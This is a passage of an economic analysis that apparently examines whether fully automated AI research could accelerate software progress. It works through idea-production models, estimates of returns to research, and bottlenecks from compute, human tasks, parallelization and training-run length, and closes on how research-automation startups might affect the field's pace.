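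In the 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues report that US research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had slowed slightly. On those figures, the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. They found a similar pattern in most of the crops and medical fields, and in more than 85% of the companies, that they studied.

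No industry can keep hiring like this forever, but an automated lab can use each improvement in its software to run more or better agents. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

### The condition for acceleration

Chan and colleagues express this with a model that economists commonly use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, E is the research effort that goes into improving it, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. One way to measure A is by the computing power that better software saves. If this year's methods match last year's performance with a third of the computing power, A has tripled.

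The exponent λ (lambda) describes what a lab gains from adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast, because the researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If β is 0, the same staff can raise A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, their yearly percentage gain halves each time A doubles.

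Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

(dA/dt) / A = A^(−β) · E^λ

With human researchers, E grows only as fast as labs can hire. Under full automation, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If an improvement halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the lab can run twice as many of them. E is then proportional to A, or E = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate becomes:

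(dA/dt) / A = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

This rises as A rises only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If r is below 1, each improvement adds too little effort to maintain that rate, and progress slows.

The step from A to E is exact only if A measures the cost of running a model. Most available data measure the cost of training one, and cheaper training lets a lab build a more capable model rather than run more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues have to assume that the extra ability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, which they admit is questionable.

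The chip industry shows that r can be well above 1 even when ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 and estimate β at 0.2 for chips, because density grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by only 7%. That makes r about 5. For the US economy as a whole, they estimate β at 3.4, which makes r about 0.3. Their measure of effort comes from research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, so these values are not directly comparable with estimates for labour alone. Chip progress did not keep speeding itself up, because better chips did not replace the engineers who had to design the next ones, but full automation would remove that limit from AI research.

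### Seventeen months or nine years

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. With these values, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.39. Each time A doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency.

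For progress to become ten times faster, A has to double log₂(10) / 0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. Rounded up to nine doublings, the total time is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

If λ were 0.7 and β were 1, the growth rate would be proportional to A^(−0.3), and each doubling would take about 23% longer than the one before. The table compares the two cases with one in which λ and β are equal. All times are in months.

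| Doubling | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = β | λ = 0.7, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 4.5 | 23.8 |
| All nine | 17 | 41 | 107 |

Nine doublings make software about 500 times as good, and they take either 17 months or nearly nine years, depending on the case. But the cases would be hard to tell apart at first. After one year, software quality would have risen about 13-fold in the first case, 6-fold in the second and 5-fold in the third. Current methods of measuring software progress are too imprecise to distinguish these reliably, so a lab could be well into an acceleration before anyone could prove it.

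The example leaves out any immediate boost from automation. Suppose replacing a lab's staff with AI systems multiplied its research effort by ten overnight. With λ = 0.7, progress would become about five times as fast. Even with β = 1, the first eight doublings would take only about 17 months. By then, progress would be slightly slower than before automation and still slowing. Automated research would therefore still have value with r below 1, but most of the benefit would come early. That might be enough for a startup that hopes to sell itself within a few years.

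The 17-month figure also depends on λ and β separately, and λ = 1.40 is hard to believe. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers usually get in each other's way. With the same r, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times faster if λ = 1, and about 44 months if λ = 0.5.

The data can't settle which pair of values is right. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production* that if effort and quality both grow exponentially, every pair with the same ratio fits equally well. In Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy, effort and quality move together so closely that 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues add that the same figures are only weak evidence that the number of researchers affects productivity at all.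 Estimates of r are usually more reliable than estimates of λ and β, but they can predict only whether progress accelerates, not how soon.

The value of r also cannot stay above 1 forever. If the pattern in the first column of the table continued without end, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that r must drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

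### Estimates for AI research

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced the estimates behind the 17-month example, which Epoch AI published in November 2025. They used the number of papers in each field as their measure of research effort. For software quality, they used earlier estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given performance had fallen. When both grow at steady rates, the model reduces to a simple ratio:

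r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research effort

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares their results with others and adds a new estimate based mainly on the falling cost of running models. The ranges for Ho and Whitfill are 90% intervals, and the other two are 95% intervals.

| Field | Estimate by | Central value of r | Range |
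|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI efficiency, mainly running costs | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. The chess estimate is the lowest, and it uses better data than the others. Erdil and colleagues could track the playing strength of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024, whereas Ho and Whitfill had a single average growth rate for each field. But chess is a much narrower problem than building a language model, and programmers may have already made a larger share of the possible improvements.

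Counting papers is a poor way to measure effort in AI, because much of the work at large labs never appears in a paper and ideas move between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and came largely from computer vision. If Ho and Whitfill left out contributors whose numbers grew more slowly than the ones they counted, they overestimated the growth in effort and underestimated r. Leaving out a faster-growing group would have the opposite effect.

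Research effort can instead be measured by counting a company's staff, but this leaves out the effort of everyone outside the company. According to Tadepalli, after ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold per year, a logarithmic growth rate of 0.85. If software quality triples every year, its logarithmic growth rate is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which gives r = 1.10 / 0.85 ≈ 1.3.

### How fast software improves

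This last calculation assumes that software quality triples each year, but researchers disagree widely about the true rate. In an article for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho collected estimates whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. If effort is measured by OpenAI's staff growth, a 10-fold rate would make r about 2.7, and the ends of Ho's range would make it 0.8 and 4.6.

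A common way to measure software progress is to compare models of similar ability and see how quickly the computing power used to train them fell. Few companies disclose how much they used, so a trend may depend on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the computing power in training. Extrapolating from those two models alone would mean that software improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

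Statistical models avoid such absurd results but need assumptions of their own. One of Ho's papers assumed that all labs had equally good software at any given time, which is plainly false. Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the paper's estimate. All these methods also rely on benchmarks, so they overstate progress if developers tune their models to the tests.

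Even an accurate rate of software progress might not measure the results of research. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10-fold a year would make DeepSeek-V3's software about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho doubts that changes in architecture and training methods can explain a gain that large, and thinks much of it comes from better data. Developers now filter their training text carefully, pay experts to write examples and use stronger models to generate more of them.

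The source of the gain matters for r. If a lab's progress came from spending more on human experts, more AI researchers would not necessarily continue it. Distillation can also make software look more efficient than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute, but only because BERT already existed. A lab can't use distillation in this way to build a model better than any it has. But agents may be able to write, filter and check training data themselves, which would make better data part of the feedback loop.

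### Gains that appear only at large scale

The most serious doubt about these estimates is that some of the measured software progress may have come from growth in computing power. Developers were training ever larger models over the same period. If the added computing power did contribute, a lab with a fixed stock of chips could not expect the same progress from research alone.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years, such as new optimizers and ways of representing word order. Together, these innovations explained less than a 10-fold improvement. Other innovations, which the team took from the literature, added less than another 10-fold gain.

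The combined effect was also smaller than the separate effects suggested. Multiplying the individual gains gave a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old one.

Most of the missing progress seems to come from changes whose benefit grows with scale. The transformer replaced an older architecture called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach an easy performance target, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one, which takes more training. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the largest models of 2023 and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed a factor of 3.7.

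If this is right, the remaining innovations improved efficiency by a factor of only about 2.6 in 11 years. Using that figure alone, Tadepalli's method would put r at about 0.1. That is too low, because the transformer was an invention, and a lab that discovered something comparable today would get its full benefit at today's scale without buying more chips. The lab would miss only the further gain that came each year as models grew. Even a smaller correction could be decisive, since r would fall from 1.89 to about 0.95 if growing compute accounted for half the measured growth rate of software quality in language models.

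The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. To reach the scale of 2023's frontier models, the team had to extend its trends by a factor of at least 100,000 in computing power, and the trends may not hold that far. The results also don't explain why models kept improving over the year before Ho's article, when training compute grew little. Ho thinks better data are a more likely reason.

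### Why r could be higher

Most estimates of r cover only pretraining, so they miss some of the labs' progress. Post-training produced the gains of early reasoning models, which Epoch AI puts at roughly a 10-fold increase in efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Harnesses also matter. With Weco's rewritten agent, a weaker model outperformed a stronger one on contest puzzles. If labs achieved these gains with effort that the estimates already count, r should be higher than estimated.

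In the model, a more capable researcher is also equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace an exceptional one. If better AI systems could make discoveries that no number of weaker ones could, research effort would grow faster than A. The tests of research agents give this some support, since agents that could carry out hundreds of experiments still dropped good hypotheses too early. More copies of the same agent would probably have repeated the mistake, while a better agent might have avoided it.

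However, there is a limit to how much a larger workforce can do at once. The model's λ stays the same whether a lab has a thousand researchers or a billion, and economists have mostly checked it against growth of a few percent a year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that even after full automation, labs may not be able to divide up, coordinate and recombine the work of millions of virtual researchers well enough for progress to accelerate. In the model, this would appear as a fall in λ, and therefore in r, as the workforce became very large.

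### Cheaper agents and more capable agents

Tadepalli's model tries to avoid treating many poor researchers as equal to one good one. It splits AI progress into efficiency, which is how much work a chip can do on tasks AI has already mastered, and capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the lab ends up waiting for people to do the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers have to cover more and more tasks.

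Each part has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates into a growth rate of 0.92 a year, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running open models on a science test. Dividing this by 0.86, the growth rate of research staff, gives an r of 1.07. A fall of about 6% in the returns to efficiency research would bring it down to 1.

For capability, Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45, derived from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes with 50% success. That length had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Converting longer horizons into a share of research work requires knowing how much of that work consists of long tasks. Tadepalli takes this from METR's test suite, which has only 15 tasks with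 measured times above four hours. These tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike the open-ended questions on which agents did worst. Progress in capability may therefore be slower than 3.45 suggests.

When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could hold back progress even if both conditions were met.

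### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of historical data will add little, and they propose experiments instead. In one, researchers would train models with every combination of old and new data and old and new algorithms to find out how much each contributes. In another, a lab would give randomly chosen researchers different amounts of computing power and compare how much they improved the software. Repeating Gundlach and colleagues' work with much larger models would show whether the gains from scale continue.

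The startups could measure λ and β on a small scale more easily than anyone else, because they can set the size of an automated workforce exactly. Recursive could give the same training task to one group of agents and to another eight times as large, with equal computing power for experiments. If the larger group made progress four times as fast, λ would be two-thirds, since 8^(2/3) = 4. To estimate β, it could give two equal groups different starting programs, one twice as efficient as the other. If the group with the better program made half the percentage improvement in the same time, β would be 1. Recursive has already run its system from both a plain transformer and Karpathy's much better file, so publishing how much effort each run took would allow a first estimate of β.

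A larger version of Weco's inconclusive ignition test could examine the remaining link in the model, whether a better agent adds to research effort.

Small tasks might give too low a value of r, because a five-minute training run has fewer possible improvements than the whole field of AI. They might also give too high a value if the improvements stopped working on larger models. Only the large labs can afford the training runs needed to test for that. Without running anything new, the labs could also report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, as Chan and colleagues want. Combined with the labs' own records of software progress, those figures would replace the paper counts and public staff numbers that current estimates depend on.

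## Limits from computing power, time and human tasks

An r above 1 implies acceleration only if additional AI researchers can always do useful work. In practice, they may have to wait for chips, for a training run to finish, or for a person to do what no agent can do yet. Any of these delays could keep progress close to its present pace, even if agents became very cheap.

### More researchers on the same chips

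Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, research labour and experiment compute are substitutes, and a lab with a fixed stock of chips can keep speeding up by adding labour. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour eventually achieves almost nothing.

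With equal weights on the two inputs, the standard formula is:

output = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here K is experiment compute and L is research labour, and both start at 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(K · L). If automation multiplies labour by 1,000 and the chips stay the same, output then rises by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output only doubles:

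output = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2.0

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | None |

The rows differ much less after a tenfold increase in labour than after a thousandfold one, so the early stages of automation may not show which row describes AI research.

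The value of 0.7 is an estimate for labour and machinery in US manufacturing. Sceptics quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) use it to argue that a shortage of chips would soon end any software-driven acceleration. But manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, where a better idea can save most of the computing a worse one would need.

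### Two opposite estimates

The value of 2.58 comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which tried to measure σ in AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated wages, the price of computing and research computing per employee. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs increased their computing per employee by more than the change in relative prices, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes.

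The result reverses if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of one large experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Under this assumption, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, even a thousand times as many researchers would make no extra progress unless they could also run more large experiments.

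The data are too weak to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how a lab divides its computing, from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and every year. The second version measures the number of large experiments by dividing research computing by training computing, so the assumption keeps that number constant for a decade, and the data can hardly show what would happen if it changed.

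The first version is also sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. With a different calculation, Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a thousandfold increase in labour would raise output about 16-fold with σ at 0.89, compared with 330-fold at 2.58.

Claude Opus 5.5's lead over the experts in TasteVal suggests that good judgement can replace a lot of computing power, at least on small tasks. The test provides less evidence about the effect of adding more researchers of the same quality, which σ measures.

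### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives several reasons why labs might avoid a shortage of chips. One is that researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate the results to larger ones. Forethought argues that the number of experiments close to the size of the largest runs has fallen over the past decade, because those runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If large experiments were essential, it argues, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

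This is a good argument against the most pessimistic version, in which σ is zero. But labs also hired many more researchers over that decade and bought far more chips for experiments of every size, so the history doesn't show what a lab could do with a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that much of the past gain came from methods whose benefit grows with scale, and a search limited to small models could reject such methods.

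Better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. Agents can also design more informative experiments and stop failing ones early. However, a lab will usually use the same method to train a better flagship model. Whitfill and Wu point out that a general gain in efficiency then leaves the number of experiments at the frontier unchanged.

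Some improvements take very little computing power to test. An engineer can check a new kernel in seconds, and repairing a bug may take only one short run. Recursive's system found many of its clearest gains in this kind of work. But a lab can speed up a kernel only up to the hardware's limit, and a model doesn't learn anything new from faster kernels alone.

Forethought estimates that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. If ρ is −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress about 10 times as fast, and no amount of labour could make it more than 32 times as fast. Forethought also gives a 10–40% chance that, despite the shortage of chips, better software alone could in less than a year have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. These estimates are one researcher's tentative judgements.

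*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the opposite assumption, that computing power for experiments is the only input to better algorithms. Under that assumption, if a lab's computing power grew half as fast, the length of the tasks its models can complete would also grow half as fast, however many AI researchers it had. Anthropic's recent acceleration doesn't fit this assumption well, unless the company greatly increased its computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects.

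A shortage of chips therefore probably wouldn't prevent an early speed-up, but it would mean that progress rises by much less than the number of AI researchers.

### The work that agents leave to people

All of this assumes that AI can do every part of a researcher's job. If agents can do only a share f of the work and do that share s times as fast, the gain is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes people 100 hours and agents can do half of it ten times as fast. People still need 50 hours and the agents need 5, so the project takes 55 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If agents can do 80% of it, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 hours, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if the agents needed no time, the speed-ups would be only 2 and 5 times.

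Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so the share of code that agents write, such as Mirendil's 99%, is not f. If coding took up 40% of the job, agents that did all of it ten times as fast would make the whole job about 1.6 times as fast. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* suggested that agents able to pass demanding engineering tests might automate half of researchers' hours, which would at most double their speed. For Discovery Loop's staff to be ten times as productive, agents would have to take over at least 90% of all their work, even if the agents did it instantly.

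The formula is too strict in assuming that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones therefore treats the strength of bottlenecks as a third factor alongside f and s. When some tasks take fewer resources, a lab can do more of those and less of the rest. It might run 20 quick tests instead of having a senior researcher spend an afternoon choosing one.

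Tadepalli allows for this by setting the elasticity of substitution between research tasks at 0.61, a value borrowed from a model of the whole economy. People then concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot do, and the ceiling with unlimited AI labour is:

ceiling = (1 / (1 − f))^(1 / (1 − σ))

This raises the ceiling from 2 to about 5.9 with half of the tasks automated, and from 5 to about 62 with 80% automated. The lower ceilings assume that σ is zero. Tadepalli considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible, so the formula supports almost any forecast until someone measures σ for research tasks.

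The share f is also rising. In Tadepalli's model, each doubling of models' time horizon, which would take a little over four months at the recent pace, lets agents take over about 60% of the remaining human work. At Anthropic, the share of work that needed closer human supervision fell by only about a quarter between March and August 2026. The two measures are not identical, and the model's reliance on tasks with clear goals may explain part of the gap.

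### What a list of tasks shows

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a better idea of what work remains for humans. It proposes a version for AI labs of O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Epoch lists more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates how far AI has automated each one, from 0 to 5. At level 3, agents do large parts of a task, but a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4, an agent does most of the task after a general request, and a person corrects and approves the result. The human work nearly disappears only at level 5.

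The "Run" category includes a lot of work that has little to do with writing new code. Staff watch training runs for problems, restore the ones that go wrong, and keep large clusters of chips healthy and the service to customers stable. An agent can read the logs at any hour, but a person has to replace broken parts. The list also separates decisions that need research taste, such as whether to scale up a particular post-training method.

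Counting automated tasks would not give the value of f, because some tasks take far more time than others. The ratings are also Epoch AI's own subjective judgements. Some tasks may disappear rather than be automated. For example, agents that share their logs may not need to write each other memos. Anthropic has gone further by dividing its model research into 378 kinds of task and weighting each by staff time, but it has published only the totals. If it published the full list with its ratings, outsiders could see which tasks were delaying the rest.

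In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop, including such obstacles. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Engineers often overestimate that help, so the true figure may be lower, but Cunningham and colleagues also find signs that it is rising.

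### Experiments that have to follow one another

More chips don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one. Running 100 five-minute experiments in sequence takes a little over eight hours, while running 100 day-long experiments takes more than three months.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual growth models leave out the limits on doing research in parallel. In those models, a lab can reach any rate of progress by adding enough researchers. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory, which could not double its productivity in ten minutes no matter how many of today's engineers worked on it. They would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

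Trammell adds a quantity called "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning whatever allows a lab to divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results, such as software that manages teams of agents. The lab's effective research effort is then either the effort it has or the effort it can use at once, whichever is smaller.

Agents are in some ways easy to coordinate, because a new copy can start with the same code, logs and instructions as the others and needs no training. Replacing people with agents could therefore bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Prime Intellect saw something similar in its speedrun test, where nearly all the models found the same useful changes.

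The outcome depends on how quickly labs get better at using many researchers at once. If this ability grows as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual predictions hold. If it grows somewhat more slowly, progress still accelerates, but later. If it grows more slowly still, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same task, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, to find the group size at which extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how much that size can change.

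### The length of each round

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines a related limit, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this the generation time. It matters because of an old argument by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, the next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years.

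The argument works only if the rounds keep getting shorter without limit. If every round takes at least a week, for example, only finitely many fit into four years, and the total improvement is finite too. Ord proves that, however large the gain in each round, a process made of separate rounds cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero fast enough.

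In the earlier example, software doubles in quality nine times in 17 months, with the last doubling taking about two weeks. If every improvement required a three-month pretraining run, a lab could complete only five rounds of improvement in that time. To achieve the same total gain, each round would have to make the software about 3.5 times as good.

Labs can avoid some of this delay, because many improvements don't require a new pretraining run. According to Ord, a round of improvement can take seconds for a change to a harness, months for a better pretraining method, and decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. But a harness is only a small part of an AI system, so Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. A lab can also use more efficient methods to shorten its training runs, but it then gives up some of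 the extra ability a full-length run would have produced.

Progress could still be very fast even if each round had a minimum length. If a lab completed one round a month, its software would become about three times as good in a year with a 10% gain per round, or about 130 times as good with a 50% gain. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, continue for a while at a high but steady rate, and then level off. Even without acceleration, research at ten times the human pace would produce a decade of progress every year.

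So the limit on time rules out the mathematical extreme but not a change fast enough to be dangerous. Ord suggests that governments could require leading labs to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Generation times would be easier to measure than r, and a sudden fall in them would be an early warning.

### Better chips as part of the loop

The limit on computing power would also loosen if AI helped to design and produce better chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, models an economy in which research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research and more chips. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

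Chip research matters in this model because its returns have diminished unusually slowly. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods. Automating 13% of tasks in every part of the economy would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere, output reaches infinity within six years.

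These thresholds are low because the model sets the elasticity between tasks at 1, so the work left to people can never become a hard bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important and find that growth can still become explosive with them, but only if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. When the loops are only just strong enough, the acceleration may take decades. The 13% is therefore more useful as evidence that chip research matters than as a forecast of when growth will take off.

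Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* makes a similar comparison, giving the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself, better chip technology about 65%, and the production of more chips about 80%. The loops most likely to keep going are also the slowest, because companies have to build factories and install machines. New chips could extend an acceleration that lasts for years, but they would come too late to help a lab that ran short of computing power in the first few months.

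### Which limit a startup reaches first

A startup will probably run short of computing power before anything else. Suppose a large lab has ten times as many chips and ten times as much research labour as a startup, and so produces ten times the output. If σ is 1, the startup can match the lab's present output by multiplying its own labour by 100, which agents might make affordable. If σ is 0.5, the startup can never exceed a fifth of that output, because even unlimited labour would only double its own. The agents also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments. The lab can also add agents.

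Human tasks affect startups and large labs differently. A startup has few people to make decisions, but they have less to do because the company has little old code and runs services for few customers. A large lab has more experts but may need many of them to approve a change to an important training run.

A small company may have an advantage on time, since Weco's rounds take hours and a large lab's pretraining runs take months. But Weco's rounds improve only a harness, and a company that rents its models has to wait for another developer to train and release a better one. Trammell's limit on coordination should affect the large labs first, because only they could run millions of AI researchers at once. A startup would run out of chips long before it had too many agents to coordinate.

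A startup may not need to complete the whole loop itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when organisations share improvements, progress across the group can become self-amplifying even if no member could achieve this alone. For example, a startup might publish a better optimizer, a large lab might use it to train its next model, and the startup's agents might then run on that model. This works only if the startup publishes its method and the lab lets outsiders use the new model for AI research.

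## How these companies could change the pace of AI progress

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be automating AI research even if none of these startups existed. The startups can still affect how fast the field moves, but most of their effects look small so far, and some partly offset each other.

### If startups add 5% to the field's research

Suppose startups add 5% to the field's research effort, and every developer can use what they discover. In the growth model described earlier, the pace of software progress is proportional to effort raised to the power λ. It would rise by about 7% if λ is 1.4, and by about 2% if λ is 0.4:

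1.05^1.4 ≈ 1.07

1.05^0.4 ≈ 1.02

Over a year, a 7% faster pace adds 26 days of software progress, and a 2% faster pace adds a week.

The faster pace would not last, because the field would use up the easier improvements sooner. If effort otherwise grew steadily, progress would slow to its old rate, but the field would stay a little ahead of where it would have been. With β at 1 and software quality tripling every year, that lead would settle at about 23 days if λ is 1.4 and a little under a week if λ is 0.4.

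The example treats the field as a single team, but a leading lab gains only from discoveries it has not already made in secret. The example also assumes that startups have as many chips per researcher as everyone else, that their methods work on large models, and that better software does not itself add researchers. It covers only software, so progress from bigger training runs would not speed up.

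For the companies that focus on automating AI research, 5% is a high estimate. Recursive, Mirendil and Discovery Loop have about 90 staff in total, by their latest known numbers, while a single large lab has thousands. The 5% figure is more plausible for research-first startups as a whole. Founder Park's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Sina, cites the investment firm Leonis Capital's finding that investors had put $94.3 billion into 119 of these startups since 2024. But many of them work on robots or scientific models, and their results may contribute little to AI research.

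### Methods that spread

A startup could affect AI progress by more than its share of the research effort if other developers adopt its methods. For example, the optimizer Muon came out of a small public contest, and developers of much larger models adopted it. Recursive and Weco have both published enough for others to build on. However, Recursive's gains on its two training benchmarks were under 3%, and nobody has shown that these gains carry over to large models.

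In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, sharing improvements between organisations can change whether those improvements lead to enough further ones to sustain an acceleration, while extra effort only speeds up progress. Suppose each improvement at a startup leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.4 at a large lab, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research, and each improvement at the lab leads to 0.7 there and 0.4 at the startup. Neither organisation could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. Together they would produce 1.1 improvements from the first one, then 1.21 in the next round, and so on.

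This works only if the lab and the startup share improvements with each other. If the lab uses the startup's methods but shares nothing in return, the gains fade after a few rounds. Large labs keep most of their methods secret, but they sell access to their models, which startups' agents can use. Nobody has measured how much each side gains from the other, so the example shows only what sharing could do.

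### People and chips from elsewhere

Much of the startups' effort comes from people who already worked in the field. All four of Discovery Loop's founders came from Google. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Ineffable, the reinforcement-learning company, has also hired from Google DeepMind. Founder Park's article compares the funding of such companies to an auction of researchers leaving large firms, in which the price depends partly on who else agrees to join.

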